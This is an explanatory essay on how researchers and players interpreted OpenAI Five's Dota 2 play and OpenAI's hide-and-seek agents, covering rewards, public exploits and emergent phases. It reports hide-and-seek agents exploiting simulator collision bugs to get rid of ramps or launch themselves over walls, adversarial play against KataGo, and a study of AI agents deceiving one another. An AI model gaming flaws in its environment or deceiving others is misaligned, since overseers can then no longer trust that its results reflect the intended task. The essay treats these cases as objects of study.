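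Observers gave different reasons for the habit. Upcomer thought the program wanted to keep up the pressure on OG. Dotabuff noticed that from about level nine, many heroes bought back immediately, teleported to a healing shrine and began killing neutral creeps in the jungle, which is usually a sign of frustration in a human player. Dotabuff concluded that the program was protecting its lead in experience and making sure it could always fight as a full team. It added that spreading gold evenly across the team helped, because no single hero was very expensive to bring back. Dotabuff's explanation fits these cases better, since the immediate aim can't always have been to continue the fight if heroes often went to the jungle first.

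The Verge's report, available from Eloti Designs as *OpenAI’s Dota 2 AI steamrolls world champion e-sports team with back-to-back victories*, was less flattering. It cited Brockman as saying that the program favored strategies with short-term gains, and it treated this as a sign of poor long-term planning. Because the report paraphrases Brockman, the judgment about planning may be the reporter's own. Player.One (2019) also attributes the preference for short-term gains to Brockman and contrasts it with human planning. Engadget's *AI defeated a top-tier 'Dota 2' esports team* added that the program had won mainly because its early gambles succeeded.

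Spectators were at least seeing a learned decision when OpenAI Five bought back. A script had controlled buybacks until December 2018. When the developers first gave the network control, it used buybacks worse than the script had, and its whole strategy began to adapt to games in which both sides misused them. The developers then gave it control in a gradually increasing share of training games, from none to all. Some human planning may have remained, because Berner and colleagues thank Adam Michalik for a "buyback saving strategy", which they do not describe. If this was a rule for keeping gold in reserve, the network learned only when to spend that gold.

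The shaped reward partly supports Dotabuff's reading. Heroes earned points for gaining gold and experience, and they kept the points for gold after spending it, so buying back did not immediately reduce their reward. If a hero used the extra time alive to gain 400 gold and 400 experience, it earned 2.4 + 0.8 = 3.2 points, before sharing and other adjustments. Any disadvantage came later, when the hero had weaker items or could not buy back in a more important fight, and the network had to learn about that by playing.

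One of those adjustments also favoured the early game. OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played, so the reward for collecting a unit of gold after half an hour was only 22% of what it was at the start. The developers did this because heroes gain far more gold and experience late in a game, and training would otherwise have concentrated on that stage.

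These incentives are also consistent with the criticism of short-term thinking. But that criticism is wrong if it means that training gave little weight to distant rewards. OpenAI Five's final training horizon was 840 seconds, or 14 minutes. With that horizon, a reward ten minutes away counts 49% as much as an immediate one. With a horizon of 180 seconds, it would count less than 4% as much.

OpenAI tested whether the network could learn from such distant rewards. It took an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with various longer horizons. Agents with longer horizons won more often against the original, up to the longest settings tested, 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains became smaller. So distant rewards did improve play. The last extension may not have mattered much, because Rerun became stronger than OpenAI Five with a horizon of only six minutes.

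The charge could also mean that the network misjudged how much buybacks would hurt later, even though training took those effects into account. The horizon experiment can't rule this out because it measured only how often the agents won. A count of early buybacks by the same agents would have been more informative, but OpenAI published none. If agents with short horizons had bought back early much more often, the habit would look like a failure to plan. If agents with long horizons had done it just as often, Dotabuff's reading would be more plausible. Irpan was unsure whether early buybacks had real value or whether the program was "just playing weird", and the evidence doesn't justify much more confidence.

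The buybacks are part of a wider pattern that Berner and colleagues describe. The program readily used up resources and powerful abilities with long recharge times, while humans tend to save them in case a better opportunity comes. Saving an ability makes sense if a better opportunity is likely, but a team that can win the current fight and then destroy a tower may have little reason to wait. The pattern alone doesn't show how far ahead the program was planning.

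In June 2018, OpenAI had drawn the opposite conclusion from similar play. It observed that its heroes gave up gold to group together and attack towers, and took this as support for its belief that the program was pursuing long-term rewards such as control of the map. But each hero earned as many points for destroying an outer tower as for collecting 375 gold, and received two thirds of those points while the tower was still losing health. Attacking a tower could therefore bring rewards within seconds, so a program with little foresight might have done it too.

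### The missing heroes

Many players thought the choice of heroes explained more than any of this. They called the program's style a "deathball", in which all five heroes move together and overwhelm one position after another. In ordinary Dota, a team can respond with split pushing, where fast heroes avoid the group and attack undefended buildings elsewhere. A commenter in gwern's thread on the match pointed out that the 17 heroes did not include the ones who make this possible. One of Dotabuff's readers thought a single Keeper of the Light, a hero who can destroy waves of creeps from a distance, might hold off the attacks until the human carries had become too strong. N0tail had planned to split up the program's heroes, but OG had to attempt this without the heroes best suited to it.

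In reply to a similar complaint, the developer FakePsyho said that the program's strategies were much more varied than a five-hero push, and that it underrated how well the push worked against humans. In self-play the defenders coordinate as well as the attackers, so the program had never learned how badly humans cope with the push. This is a good reason to doubt that the program had tuned the tactic to beat people. But the defenders in self-play had no Keeper of the Light either, so the program could have overrated the tactic for the full game even if it underrated it against OG.

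The hero pool may also have affected how the teams shared gold. Some of the heroes who benefit most from a large share of their team's gold, such as Terrorblade and Phantom Lancer, fight with illusions, which the rules excluded. Without these heroes, a team has less to gain from making one hero rich. This could help explain why OG's habit of concentrating gold, formed in the full game, served them less well here. It can't explain why the two teams shared gold so differently, since both chose from the same 17 heroes.

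OpenAI had reasons to think its method could handle more heroes. It reported training with up to 25 heroes and bringing the new ones to about the 95th percentile of human players. In a smaller experiment, a pool of 80 heroes slowed early training by only about 20%. Both results concern how fast the program learns, and OpenAI did not say whether the versions with more heroes still grouped together, shared gold evenly or bought back early.

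nadipity said that the developers began with heroes they thought would be easy to learn, mostly ones with ranged attacks and straightforward abilities, and later added others for balance. They did not choose the pool to favour a style. The program's style also changed within this pool. Berner and colleagues summarise human accounts that later versions avoided fights and gathered resources when they were behind, which the early versions could not do. The OG match was a poor test of this. gwern remarked that OG never pushed the program far enough to show whether its play still deteriorated in a long game, and a team with split-pushing heroes would have had a better chance of finding out.

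## April 2019 and after: what people learned by playing against and beside OpenAI Five

OG had only two games to look for weaknesses in OpenAI Five. Five days later, OpenAI let anyone play against it, and more than three thousand teams did.

A spectator who suspects that the program ignores invisible heroes has to wait for a hero to turn invisible near it, and by then the game may differ from the last one in many other ways. An opponent can test the suspicion by turning invisible, walking up to a tower and seeing how the program responds, then doing the same in the next game. But opponents also want to win, so they change several things at once, and few repeat a failed idea to check whether it caused the failure.

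OpenAI's regular test opponents had learned things by playing against the program that spectators did not report. nadipity, the developer who hosted the question session, said that test teams had noticed it behaved slightly differently on the two sides of the map. As Dire, for example, it put too much priority on taking one of Radiant's outer towers. nadipity also said that when a human and the program raced for something predictable, such as a bonus that appears at a known time, the human almost always won. On this account, the program's reactions looked superhuman mostly because surprise did not slow it down. A team can use such patterns without knowing what causes them.

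### The bot that professionals could not beat

People had already tested the one-on-one bot in 2017. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists the bot's results from the week of that year's International. On 7 August it won eight of nine games against three strong players, who all expected Sumail, a leading one-on-one player, to work out how to beat it. Arteezy, who lost to it 10–0 on 9 August, expected the same. On 10 August Sumail lost 6–0 and called the bot unbeatable.

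But the bot had trained for another day by then. Sumail also played the version that had beaten Arteezy and won two of three games. That is a small sample, but it suggests Arteezy was right about the version he played.

The bot's one loss on 7 August was to Pajkatt, who bought a magic wand unusually early. The wand gains charges when an enemy casts spells nearby, and its owner can turn them into health. Pajkatt baited the bot into a fight and then healed. OpenAI explained that the bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight but had never played against an early wand, so the developers added the item to its training. Sumail pointed out that by Thursday the bot was casting some of its attacking spells from out of its opponent's sight. Spells cast this way add no charge to the opponent's wand, a rule the developers had not known about. The bot had presumably picked up the habit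 after the wand entered its training.

On Wednesday, the latest version of the bot lost a lot of health at the start of each game, and the developers considered going back to an older one. Then they noticed how well it played afterwards, and concluded that it was baiting the other copies into attacking too aggressively. With more self-play, the bot learned to counter this tactic.

At the same International, attendees played more than 1,000 games against the bot and tried to beat it by any means they could think of. Some kept luring the bot's creeps away as soon as they appeared, until dozens were following the player around the map. Without its creeps, the bot eventually lost its tower. Others bought two items that made them faster than the bot at the start, killed it early and used their lead to kill it again. Several very good players killed it at level 1 by landing three to five damaging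 spells in quick succession. The Dota personality SirActionSlacks tried to distract the bot with couriers, but failed.

The creep trick is the most informative of these because it exploits a gap in the bot's experience and doesn't require exceptional aim. A copy of the bot would probably never have tried it, so the bot would have had no practice stopping it. The professionals were better players than most of the attendees, but they had come to win a normal game and had less reason to try something so strange.

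### Four days against the public

OpenAI wanted to know whether the five-hero program had gaps of this kind, so from 18 to 21 April 2019 it ran the OpenAI Five Arena, in which 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against the program. Berner and colleagues report that the program won 99.4% of the games. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times.

The program's 7,215 wins include 3,140 games that the humans abandoned, sometimes straight after the draft. Berner and colleagues counted these as wins because OpenAI Five never abandons a game. Without them, it won 4,075 of 4,117 games (99.0%), and humans won about one game in 98 instead of one in 173. The humans' true win rate probably lies between these two figures. Leaving out every abandoned game makes the rate too high, since people often quit because they were losing, but counting them all includes games that ended before anyone had moved, which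 are no evidence about the program's play.

Either way, the percentage depends heavily on who was playing. The first human win came after more than six hours, in the 459th game, when the Thai professional team Alpha Red beat the program. According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, the players who beat the program had an average rating of 6,500. In 2017 OpenAI put 58% of players below 3,000 and 99.99% below 7,500, so these were very strong players. Even so, teams with at least one win won only 24% of their games, which works out to about 133 losses in about 175 games.

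In *OpenAI Finals*, Irpan (2019) expected somebody to find a simple trick that the program could not handle, and thought the number of people trying would matter more than their skill. The winners' ratings suggest that skill mattered a great deal. Brockman told GamesBeat that nobody had found the easy exploits that defeat hand-programmed bots. He had an interest in saying so, but if players had found a trick as simple as the one with the creeps, some ordinary players should have won, and there should have been far more than 42 wins overall.

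In Go, by contrast, the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games in 2023 against a version of KataGo, a program stronger than any human. Pelrine slowly encircled its stones, a method researchers had found by training another program to beat KataGo. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three kinds of defence and reported in 2025 that some stopped the known attacks, but that newly trained attackers still beat all three.

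### Whether the public improved

Players used Reddit and Discord to pool what they found. Sputnik's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 Video Game Bots Can Beat Top Players* (2019) quotes the Swedish player Wagamama as writing, "The bots are locked." Another player added that the humans, unlike the bots, were learning and would win.

The facts behind this were right. David Farhi, one of the developers, explained in nadipity's session that OpenAI had exported a frozen copy of the network a few days earlier and that it did not learn from Arena games. Even if it had, the human games would have been far outnumbered by the millions it played against itself.

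The running totals suggest that the public as a whole hardly improved against OpenAI Five, unless weaker teams joined later and hid the improvement. When Sputnik published its report on 20 April, nine teams had beaten the program once each in 1,932 games, a rate of 0.47%. Humans won 33 of the remaining 5,325 games, or 0.62%, but one team won ten games in a row, at least nine of them after the report. Without that team's wins, the later rate falls to about 0.45%.

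The other published figures support this. GamesBeat reports that four teams won at least two games in a row, and WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* mentions two teams with streaks of between three and ten wins. Given 42 wins by 29 teams, these figures are consistent only if one team won ten games, one won three, two won two each and the other 25 won once. GamesBeat also counts three teams that won three games, but that would push the total above 42. One team therefore accounted for almost a quarter of the program's losses.

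### The team that won ten times

While the Arena was still running, Brockman said teams were winning by exploiting every weakness they could find, building up resources gradually and taking care to "never engage Five in a fair fight." After the Benchmark, gwern had suggested a similar strategy of enduring the early pressure and getting to a later stage of the game.

An undated article on the Arena, *OpenAI’s bots trounced humans 7,215 to 42 in Dota 2*, gives a more specific, though second-hand, account of the ten-win team. The players relied on split pushing and avoided team fights. They also killed the program's creeps before they reached the players' base. Buildings there are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are near, so the program's heroes could not break through. The players used invisibility to escape ambushes and to get away after attacking buildings. They bought items that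 do extra damage to buildings, and once the program's ancient was exposed, they destroyed it quickly because the program's heroes were slow to defend it.

Critics of the OG match had argued that OpenAI's 17 heroes left out the ones who make split pushing possible, but the ten-win team managed without them. N0tail's plan to split up the program's heroes and exploit their flaws therefore seems to have been sound, even though OG could not make it work in two games. His forecast that OG would win very reliably after fifty games also seems more credible, since one team did learn to win reliably. But more than three thousand other teams did not, and nobody knows whether OG would have.

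The network was frozen, so a team faced the same policy in every game. If a trick stopped working or the team began to win more often, the cause was not a change in the program. But the program's choices were partly random and the heroes differed from game to game, so a single win is weak evidence that a strategy works. Ten wins in a row are much stronger evidence, because a team with an even chance in each game would manage that about once in 1,024 attempts.

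The streak shows that the strategy worked as a whole, but not which parts of it were necessary. To find out, the team would have had to drop one part, such as invisibility, and keep the rest the same, which few people would do while they were winning.

The cause of the slow defence is also uncertain. The article attributes it to the program not understanding that it had to protect its ancient. Another possibility is that copies of the program may rarely have attacked the ancient without first winning a fight, so the network had little practice in defending it against anything else. Brockman, whom the article quotes, distinguished between the scripted parts of the program, a weakness that more training would not change, and things like invisibility, which he thought the network could still learn to handle. More training could have tested this, as it had with Pajkatt's wand, but OpenAI ended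 the training run on 22 April, the day after the Arena closed.

Some weaknesses probably came from gaps in the network's input. A reader in nadipity's session wrote that the network did not receive the position of Shrapnel, and that its heroes could locate a Fissure only by trying to walk through it. Zhang agreed, and added that developers would forget to include some observations in any such project. If the network already lacked this information in August 2018, that is the best explanation for the hero that stood still behind a Fissure at the Benchmark. An opponent could exploit the fault without knowing its cause, and would find it very hard to tell from play alone whether the network lacked the information or had learned to use it badly.

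### Playing on the same side

After the games against OG, OpenAI staged a match between mixed teams of humans and AI. Sheever and Blitz played with three heroes controlled by OpenAI Five, against Capitalist and ODPixel with another three. In training, copies of the network had always controlled the whole team. OpenAI had considered such a match for The International in 2018 but assumed it would need special training. OpenAI (2019) reported being very surprised at how well it worked without any.

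Sheever enjoyed playing beside OpenAI Five. She said that a Viper controlled by the program had sacrificed itself for her, apparently trusting that she knew what she was doing when she did not. "But, you know, he believed in me," she said, adding that human teammates seldom did. Other testers told OpenAI that they felt supported and had learned from their AI teammates. One spectator, gwern, was less charmed, calling the match "pretty boring" and reporting growing embarrassment on humanity's behalf after about an hour of it.

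We can learn a lot from Sheever's account about how it felt to play with the program, but little about why the Viper died. A copy of the network in Sheever's position might have followed up the attack and made the sacrifice worthwhile. The Viper may have failed to adjust to a human teammate, even though its behavior felt like trust. Full team spirit also helps explain the unselfishness.

Players can also feel supported by a teammate they cannot predict, such as a hero that always surprises them by arriving when they are in trouble. OpenAI could have measured how well players predicted the program by stopping recorded games at chosen moments and asking the human players where each of its heroes would go in the next minute. Asking the same questions about human teammates would have provided a comparison. Sheever already knew what the Viper had done when she made her remark about it.

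Displaying the program's plans could make its heroes easier to predict. Jonathan Raiman, one of the developers, said in nadipity's session that extra predictions from the network showed its heroes committing to particular towers 60 to 90 seconds ahead, and OpenAI released a video that shows these predictions as lines on the map. A teammate who sees a line knows where a hero is probably going and can help or stay away, but still has to guess why.

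The public preferred playing with the program to playing against it. The Verge's *Feeble humans prove no match for OpenAI’s Dota 2 gods* reports more than 35,000 cooperative games in the Arena, about five times the number of competitive ones. This suggests that people found cooperative play fun. Zhang said during the event that the developers had not fully researched how the program behaved with human teammates, and hoped that these games would provide data.

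### Whether people changed how they played

The clearest case of a human learning from these programs dates from 2017. One of OpenAI's testers, a semi-professional, trailed Arteezy throughout a match but surprised him with a strategy learned by playing against the bot. Arteezy said afterwards that another professional, Paparazi, had once used it against him, but that it was not common. The bot had therefore rediscovered a rare human tactic.

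OpenAI Five was harder to copy. Dotabuff's *What can we learn from OpenAI* (2019) attributed the AI's victory over OG mostly to correct split-second decisions, such as whom to attack and how long a hero could survive, and doubted that people could learn much from them. Professionals also had little reason to study a 17-hero version of the game, because their tournaments used the full version.

OG won The International again in August 2019, four months after losing to the program. N0tail's comments after the April match don't show that playing the program helped, because they were about how to beat it rather than what OG might learn from it. No one seems to have published a measurement of whether OG or anyone else played differently afterwards. An obvious test would be to count early buybacks before and after April, both in OG's games and in those of teams that had never played the program.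 The count before April would matter most, because Dotabuff found it ironic that OG, of all teams, lost to winning buybacks, which suggests that OG was already known for them.

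## September 2019: how researchers identified six phases of hide-and-seek

Professional players and commentators could say when OpenAI Five did something unusual, because they knew how people play Dota 2. But when OpenAI published its hide-and-seek experiment on 17 September 2019, only the researchers who had built that version of the game knew it well, so they had to decide for themselves what counted as a strategy. They named six, although they had expected the fourth to be the last.

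### The rules

Each team had one to three agents, and the arena contained three to nine boxes, two ramps and immovable walls whose layout changed from game to game. The seekers could not move for the first 96 of each game's 240 steps, so the hiders had time to run away or rearrange the arena.

An agent could move across the floor, turn, grab an object in front of it, and lock objects in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. An agent saw other agents and objects only if they were in its line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front of it. It also had a ring of sensors that measured distances. Unlike the copies of OpenAI Five, the agents had no link between their networks, and each acted on its own observations and memory.

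After the preparation period, each hider received +1 for every step in which all hiders were out of sight and −1 otherwise, so even a well-hidden hider lost a point when a seeker could see a teammate. Seekers received the opposite reward. If all the hiders stayed hidden for 100 of the 144 remaining steps, each hider finished with 100 − 44 = 56 points and each seeker with −56. Agents received no reward for touching, moving or locking objects.

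### What the agents learned to do

At first the seekers learned to chase and the hiders to run away. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build forts by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. Seekers could not see or get inside. After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to push a ramp up to a fort, climb it and jump in.

The hiders learned to counter this within 10 million more games. During the preparation period, they moved the ramps to the edge of the arena, far from where they would build, and locked them there. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* also shows hiders keeping a ramp inside their fort. The name "ramp defence" covers both tactics, though they look quite different on a recording.

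Baker and colleagues originally believed that this would be the last phase, because the hiders seemed to have removed the seekers' only tool. They would have appeared to be right for some 270 million games. After 380 million games in total, the seekers began to push a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the fort. The researchers called this box surfing. The hiders responded by locking every box they did not need and then building their fort.

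| Phase | Team that changed | Games played before it appeared | Where to look for it in the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both | Early in training | Little use of objects |
| Fort building | Hiders | About 25 million | Boxes moved and locked during preparation |
| Ramp use | Seekers | About 100 million | Ramps moved after preparation |
| Ramp defence | Hiders | About 110 million | Ramps moved and locked during preparation |
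| Box surfing | Seekers | About 380 million | Boxes moved after preparation |
| Surf defence | Hiders | About 458 million, according to Quanta | More boxes locked during preparation |

These numbers are approximate. In the researchers' comparison of training set-ups, which VentureBeat cites, the standard network needed 132.3 million games and 34 hours to reach ramp defence, about a fifth more games than the 110 million in the main account. Agents adopt a strategy gradually, so its starting point depends on how common it has to be before someone counts it.

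### How a seeker can ride a box

A person walks by pushing backwards against the floor. The simulated agents had no feet, so their movement action simply applied a horizontal force to their own bodies, and it worked whether or not they were on the floor. The grab action tied an agent to the object it was holding. If a seeker stood on a box, grabbed it and pushed itself forward, the box had to come along. Ignoring friction, the two accelerated together at

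*a* = *F* / (*m*ₐ + *m*ᵦ)

where *F* is the force of the movement action, *m*ₐ is the mass of the agent and *m*ᵦ is the mass of the box. A person who tried this would get nowhere, because their feet would push the box backwards as hard as it carried them forwards.

Surfing worked against ramp defence because seekers could still climb a locked ramp, even though they couldn't move it. They needed a ramp to get onto a box, and the hiders had left ramps standing and spare boxes unlocked. But a seeker had to fetch a box, push it to the ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box, hold on and steer, and it got no reward until it could see a hider. Surfing probably took so much longer to appear than ramp use because some seekers first had to complete most of this sequence by accident.

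In its launch tweet, which The Sociable reproduces, OpenAI described the agents as using tools "to break our simulated physics". Engadget went further with its headline, *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek*. Both descriptions are misleading for box surfing. The simulator applied the force as its designers had specified, and no rule prohibited riding on boxes. Cheating also requires a player to know or at least suspect that something is forbidden, and the agents had no information about which moves the researchers would consider fair.

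The tweet fits two other tricks better. Benson reports in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek* that hiders got rid of ramps by pushing them through the outer walls at certain angles. According to Packt Hub, seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Both tricks relied on errors in how the simulator handled collisions between solid objects.

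In another case the researchers changed the incentives. Without a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders occasionally learned to take a box and run away with it forever. This was a good way to stay out of sight, but the researchers wanted to confine play to a reasonable space, so they used the penalty to discourage it. They allowed box surfing, which became the fifth phase. The list of phases therefore depends partly on which unexpected strategies the researchers chose to allow.

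### Watching, then counting

Baker told Benson that training took five days, with about 4,000 games running in parallel. The total was nearly 500 million games, not the 4,000 given in the article's subheading. At one minute per game, a person would need about 900 years to watch them all. The researchers watched samples, described the strategies they recognised, and matched them to simple statistics from three independent training runs. They recorded the greatest distance any box or ramp moved and the number of boxes and ramps agents had locked, both during the preparation period and over the whole game.

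The preparation counts are the easiest to interpret. The seekers could not move during preparation, so any object that was moved or locked then must have been moved or locked by the hiders. When hiders learned to build forts, they moved and locked boxes far more during this period, and sceptics could check the researchers' description of the clips against this increase. The counts also show that the behaviour was common, which a clip cannot show.

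After preparation, either team could have moved a ramp. OpenAI also noted in its blog post that total movement leaves out direction. A ramp that a seeker pushes ten metres towards a fort adds as much to the total as one that a hider pushes ten metres away from it. Even during preparation, distance alone would not show whether hiders were taking the ramps to the edge or into their shelter. The counts were useful because the researchers had watched the agents play and already had an idea of what the changes meant. Someone who saw only the counts could tell that play had changed but would often have to guess how.

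The reward was even less informative. The two teams' rewards were opposites, so a single curve shows which side was gaining, but a flat curve could mean either that both sides had stopped learning or that both were improving equally fast. Surf defence is the clearest example. Baker and colleagues note that the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock all the boxes. An observer who saw only the curve would have concluded that the seekers were improving and the hiders had found no answer, and would have missed the sixth phase. The defence was useful but did not stop the seekers from gaining. Perhaps the hiders did not always finish locking the boxes in time, or the seekers were also getting better at ordinary searching, but these explanations can't be distinguished from the reward alone.

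Three years later, Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues at Google checked some of the phase names without relying on human judgement to sort the games. In *Beyond Rewards* (2022), they took four saved versions of the agents, which OpenAI had released with the labels "running and chasing", "fort building", "ramp use" and "ramp defense". They recorded 100 games from each version, with two agents per team, and mixed the recordings. They then trained a program, without rewards or labels, to compress each game into a short list of numbers from which it could reconstruct the agents' actions. Games with similar play should end up with similar numbers. When the researchers added OpenAI's labels afterwards, the groups of games with similar numbers corresponded well to them.

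This is good evidence that the four versions played differently and that human viewers did not just imagine the differences. It is weaker evidence that training passed through four distinct phases, because OpenAI had picked these versions for their distinctive behaviour. Versions from widely separated points in training could be easy to tell apart even if behaviour had changed gradually. A better test would use versions saved at regular intervals and check whether the games still formed separate groups. The comparison also left out box surfing and surf defence, the two phases that had surprised the researchers.

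The program placed ramp defence slightly closer to fort building than to ramp use, although ramp defence directly followed ramp use in training. This does not fit the usual story of steady escalation. Omidshafiei and colleagues suggest that seekers have trouble finding the hiders during both fort building and ramp defence. If so, the program may have grouped the games partly by how well the hiders were doing, whereas OpenAI's researchers had named each phase after the behaviour that was new.

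### A sequence that depends on the setting

The six phases seem to have depended on how much the training environment varied, though retellings of the experiment often imply that any competing agents would go through them. Baker and colleagues compared different training environments and saw all six phases with the full range of random variation. When they reduced the variation in such things as the number of agents, the objects and the layout, some versions of the game produced only four phases and others only two.

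The researchers had described the process as an autocurriculum, in which each side's new strategy creates a new problem for the other. The comparison only partly supports this, because competition was present in every version and so cannot be sufficient for all six phases. Variety may help by occasionally producing a convenient starting position, such as a box beside a ramp. It may also prevent the hiders from relying on a hiding place that works in only one layout. The number of phases alone is not enough to determine which of these effects mattered.

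The researchers also varied the batch size, the amount of experience the network learns from in each adjustment. With the two smallest batch sizes, the agents never reached ramp defence in the games allotted. Prior knowledge can drastically shorten learning. *AgentGarten* (2026) reports that agents built on pretrained models used ramps and built shelters within a handful of games.

There is also little reason to think surf defence was the end of the sequence. *Ready or Not*, a short account of the experiment, calls it the "final, unbeatable strategy", and the World Economic Forum's *Clever hide-and-seek AIs learn to use tools and break the rules* (2019) says it seems to be the last strategy. But the hiders' results were still getting worse when they used it. Training stopped within about 40 million games of its appearance, while the seekers had needed 270 million to get past ramp defence.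 If the researchers had stopped after 300 million games, they would have reported four phases and might well have called the fourth unbeatable.

### Did the hiders divide the work?

Viewers of the clips often comment on how well the hiders cooperate. Sometimes two hiders each bring a box to the same building site. According to the World Economic Forum's article, there was often too little time for both hiders to go after the ramps, so one prepared the fort while the other went on "ramp patrol".

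The researchers had a number to go with such scenes. In the last phase, teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. They took this as evidence of cooperation. It does show that additional hiders contributed, but hiders who ignored each other could have produced much the same figures. Suppose that a lone hider manages to lock 73% of the boxes, and that each extra hider would also lock a random 73% if it were alone. The share that at least one of them locks is then

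1 − 0.27ⁿ

for *n* hiders.

| Hiders | Share of boxes locked if they ignore each other | Increase over one hider | Increase the researchers reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | – | – |
| 2 | 93% | 27% | 25% |
| 3 | 98% | 34% | 36% |

The 73% is an assumption chosen to give a close match, and real hiders do not pick boxes at random. But the example shows that the reported increases could occur without any division of labour, though they don't rule it out. Even a team that divided the work perfectly would gain little from a third hider, because the number of boxes limits how many it can lock.

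The recordings could provide better evidence. If hiders divide the work, two of them should head for the same box less often than chance would predict, and a hider should go elsewhere when it sees a teammate approaching a box. Another test would be to replace one hider with an agent that does nothing and see whether the other takes over its share. If the remaining hider still left alone the ramp its partner usually moved, the two had probably learned fixed habits that happened to fit together.

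### Jelly monsters

The agents were plain spheres in the simulation, but the public saw small, brightly coloured characters with large heads, wide eyes and permanent smiles. Quanta's reporter called them "little jelly monsters" and "adorable bumblers", and explained that the design was meant to make the agents easy to observe and to suit the playful game.

The eyes made the games easier to follow. Whether a seeker can see a hider depends on which way the seeker is facing, and that is hard to tell with a plain sphere. The smiles corresponded to nothing in the simulation. A seeker wore the same smile whether it had just jumped into a fort or had spent the whole game stuck behind a wall, but it is hard not to see some satisfaction in the smile of a seeker that has just jumped into a fort.

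OpenAI also chose which games to show. Its clips gave a successful example of each phase, and some illustrations used a simplified arena with a single room in one corner, which is easier to follow. In that arena, hiders can make a fort by blocking the doorways, while in an open space they have to build one out of boxes. Successful examples are a sensible way to explain a strategy, but they don't show how often the hiders left a gap, ran out of time or locked the wrong box.

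Baker's personal website listed coverage in the Financial Times, Vox, New Scientist and several other outlets. Some accounts got details of the experiment wrong. The World Economic Forum's article called the environment Polyworld, which is the name of a much older simulation of artificial life. Quanta wrongly wrote that agents could push the walls around, that only hiders could lock things, and that seekers lost a point if they had found nobody by the end of the round. The last mistake affects how readers understand the agents. If only the final result were rewarded, the time a hider spent out of sight would not matter. In the real game every step counted, so a hider gained by delaying a seeker for 50 steps even if it was then caught.

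Quanta also included people who were less impressed. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss company Nnaisense, saw no new methods and asked why anyone should be surprised after Dota and StarCraft. Baker himself said that the agents were "so far from anything we would consider intelligent or sentient". His co-author Igor Mordatch said that the agents' behaviour seemed humanlike, but that it was unclear whether their knowledge was organised in a humanlike way. The team tried to find out by giving the agents new tasks, with mixed results.

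### "Tool use" and "defence"

The wording influenced readers at least as much as the pictures did. Baker and colleagues wrote that the hiders learned to "intentionally modify their environment". Quanta wrote that the hiders "retaliated" against the ramps, and VentureBeat wrote that they "protected each other as a team".

"Tool use" mostly describes what anyone can see on the recording. A seeker moves a ramp to a wall, climbs it and gets into a place it could not reach before. The term is a stronger claim if it means that the seeker knows what a ramp is for. A seeker that knows this should leave the ramp alone when the hiders are standing in the open, and observers could check this by counting how often it does.

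"Defence" is harder to justify as a description of a single game. The hiders lock the ramps while the seekers are standing still, before anyone has attacked. A hider would do this whether it expected a seeker to climb the ramp or locked every ramp out of habit. Researchers could distinguish the two by placing a ramp where no seeker could reach it. A hider that locked ramps only to stop seekers from climbing them would ignore this one and use the time to build. "Defence" is well supported as a description of training, however, because ramp locking appeared soon after seekers began to use ramps and kept them from using ramps in the same way again.

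The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "free-floating rationale" for a reason why a behaviour is useful, whether or not the creature has that reason in mind. *Understanding the Unforeseen via the Intentional Stance* (2022) applies the idea to simulated agents that learn by reinforcement to use knives and axes. The agents learn what brings reward, and an observer has to work out the rationale. In this sense, the hiders' behaviour has a defensive rationale, though what they anticipate remains an open question.

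Researchers still argue about such vocabulary. One objection is that people label a behaviour with a psychological term and then treat the label as proof of a mental state. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of AI agents that deceive one another, responds that an observer who attributes a goal to an agent after watching the first half of a recording can predict the second half much better. The study makes no claim about what the agent has in mind.

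This also works for hide-and-seek, up to a point. A viewer who knows about box surfing can easily understand why a seeker pushes a box towards a locked ramp, and can quickly predict its next few moves by thinking "it wants to get over the wall". But the researchers had known the seekers' goal from the start, since they wrote the reward. Knowing the goal did not help them foresee box surfing, because they did not know that their simulator allowed it.

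## Testing what the hide-and-seek agents had learned

A recording can show a hider locking a ramp, but not whether the hider has learned anything about ramps that it could use outside the game. Watching also takes time, and Baker and colleagues warned that judging progress this way would become intractable as environments grew and agents kept finding new strategies. They did not expect ratings such as Elo, used in chess, to solve the problem, because a rising rating shows that the latest agents beat earlier ones, but not whether they found a new strategy or got better at an old one. So the researchers tested trained agents on five tasks outside hide-and-seek.

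### Five tasks

The tasks used the same kinds of objects, observations and actions as the game. The researchers compared agents from hide-and-seek with two baselines, a network with random parameters and one that had first trained on a curiosity reward, which an agent earns by reaching situations it has rarely been in.

| Test | What the agent had to do | How agents from hide-and-seek did |
|---|---|---|
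| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear to the left or right and say how many went each way | Slightly worse than the curiosity-trained agent |
| Lock and return | Find and lock a box in an arena with six rooms, then go back to the start | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it had to discover, using ramps to get between rooms without doors | Slightly better than both baselines |
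| Construction from a blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter of boxes around a fixed cylinder | Same final score as the random network, but learned slightly more slowly |

In every task except object counting, the agents trained on the new task, and the researchers compared how fast they learned and how well they did in the end. The researchers also reset the last layer of each network, which turns its internal numbers into actions. The results therefore show how much hide-and-seek training helped the agents learn a new task, not what they would do in it without further training.

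Object counting instead tested whether a small classifier could read the answer from the agent's hidden state. The agent could not move, and the researchers froze its network and trained only the classifier. A low score could mean that the agent never stored the answer, or that it stored the answer in a form the classifier could not use.

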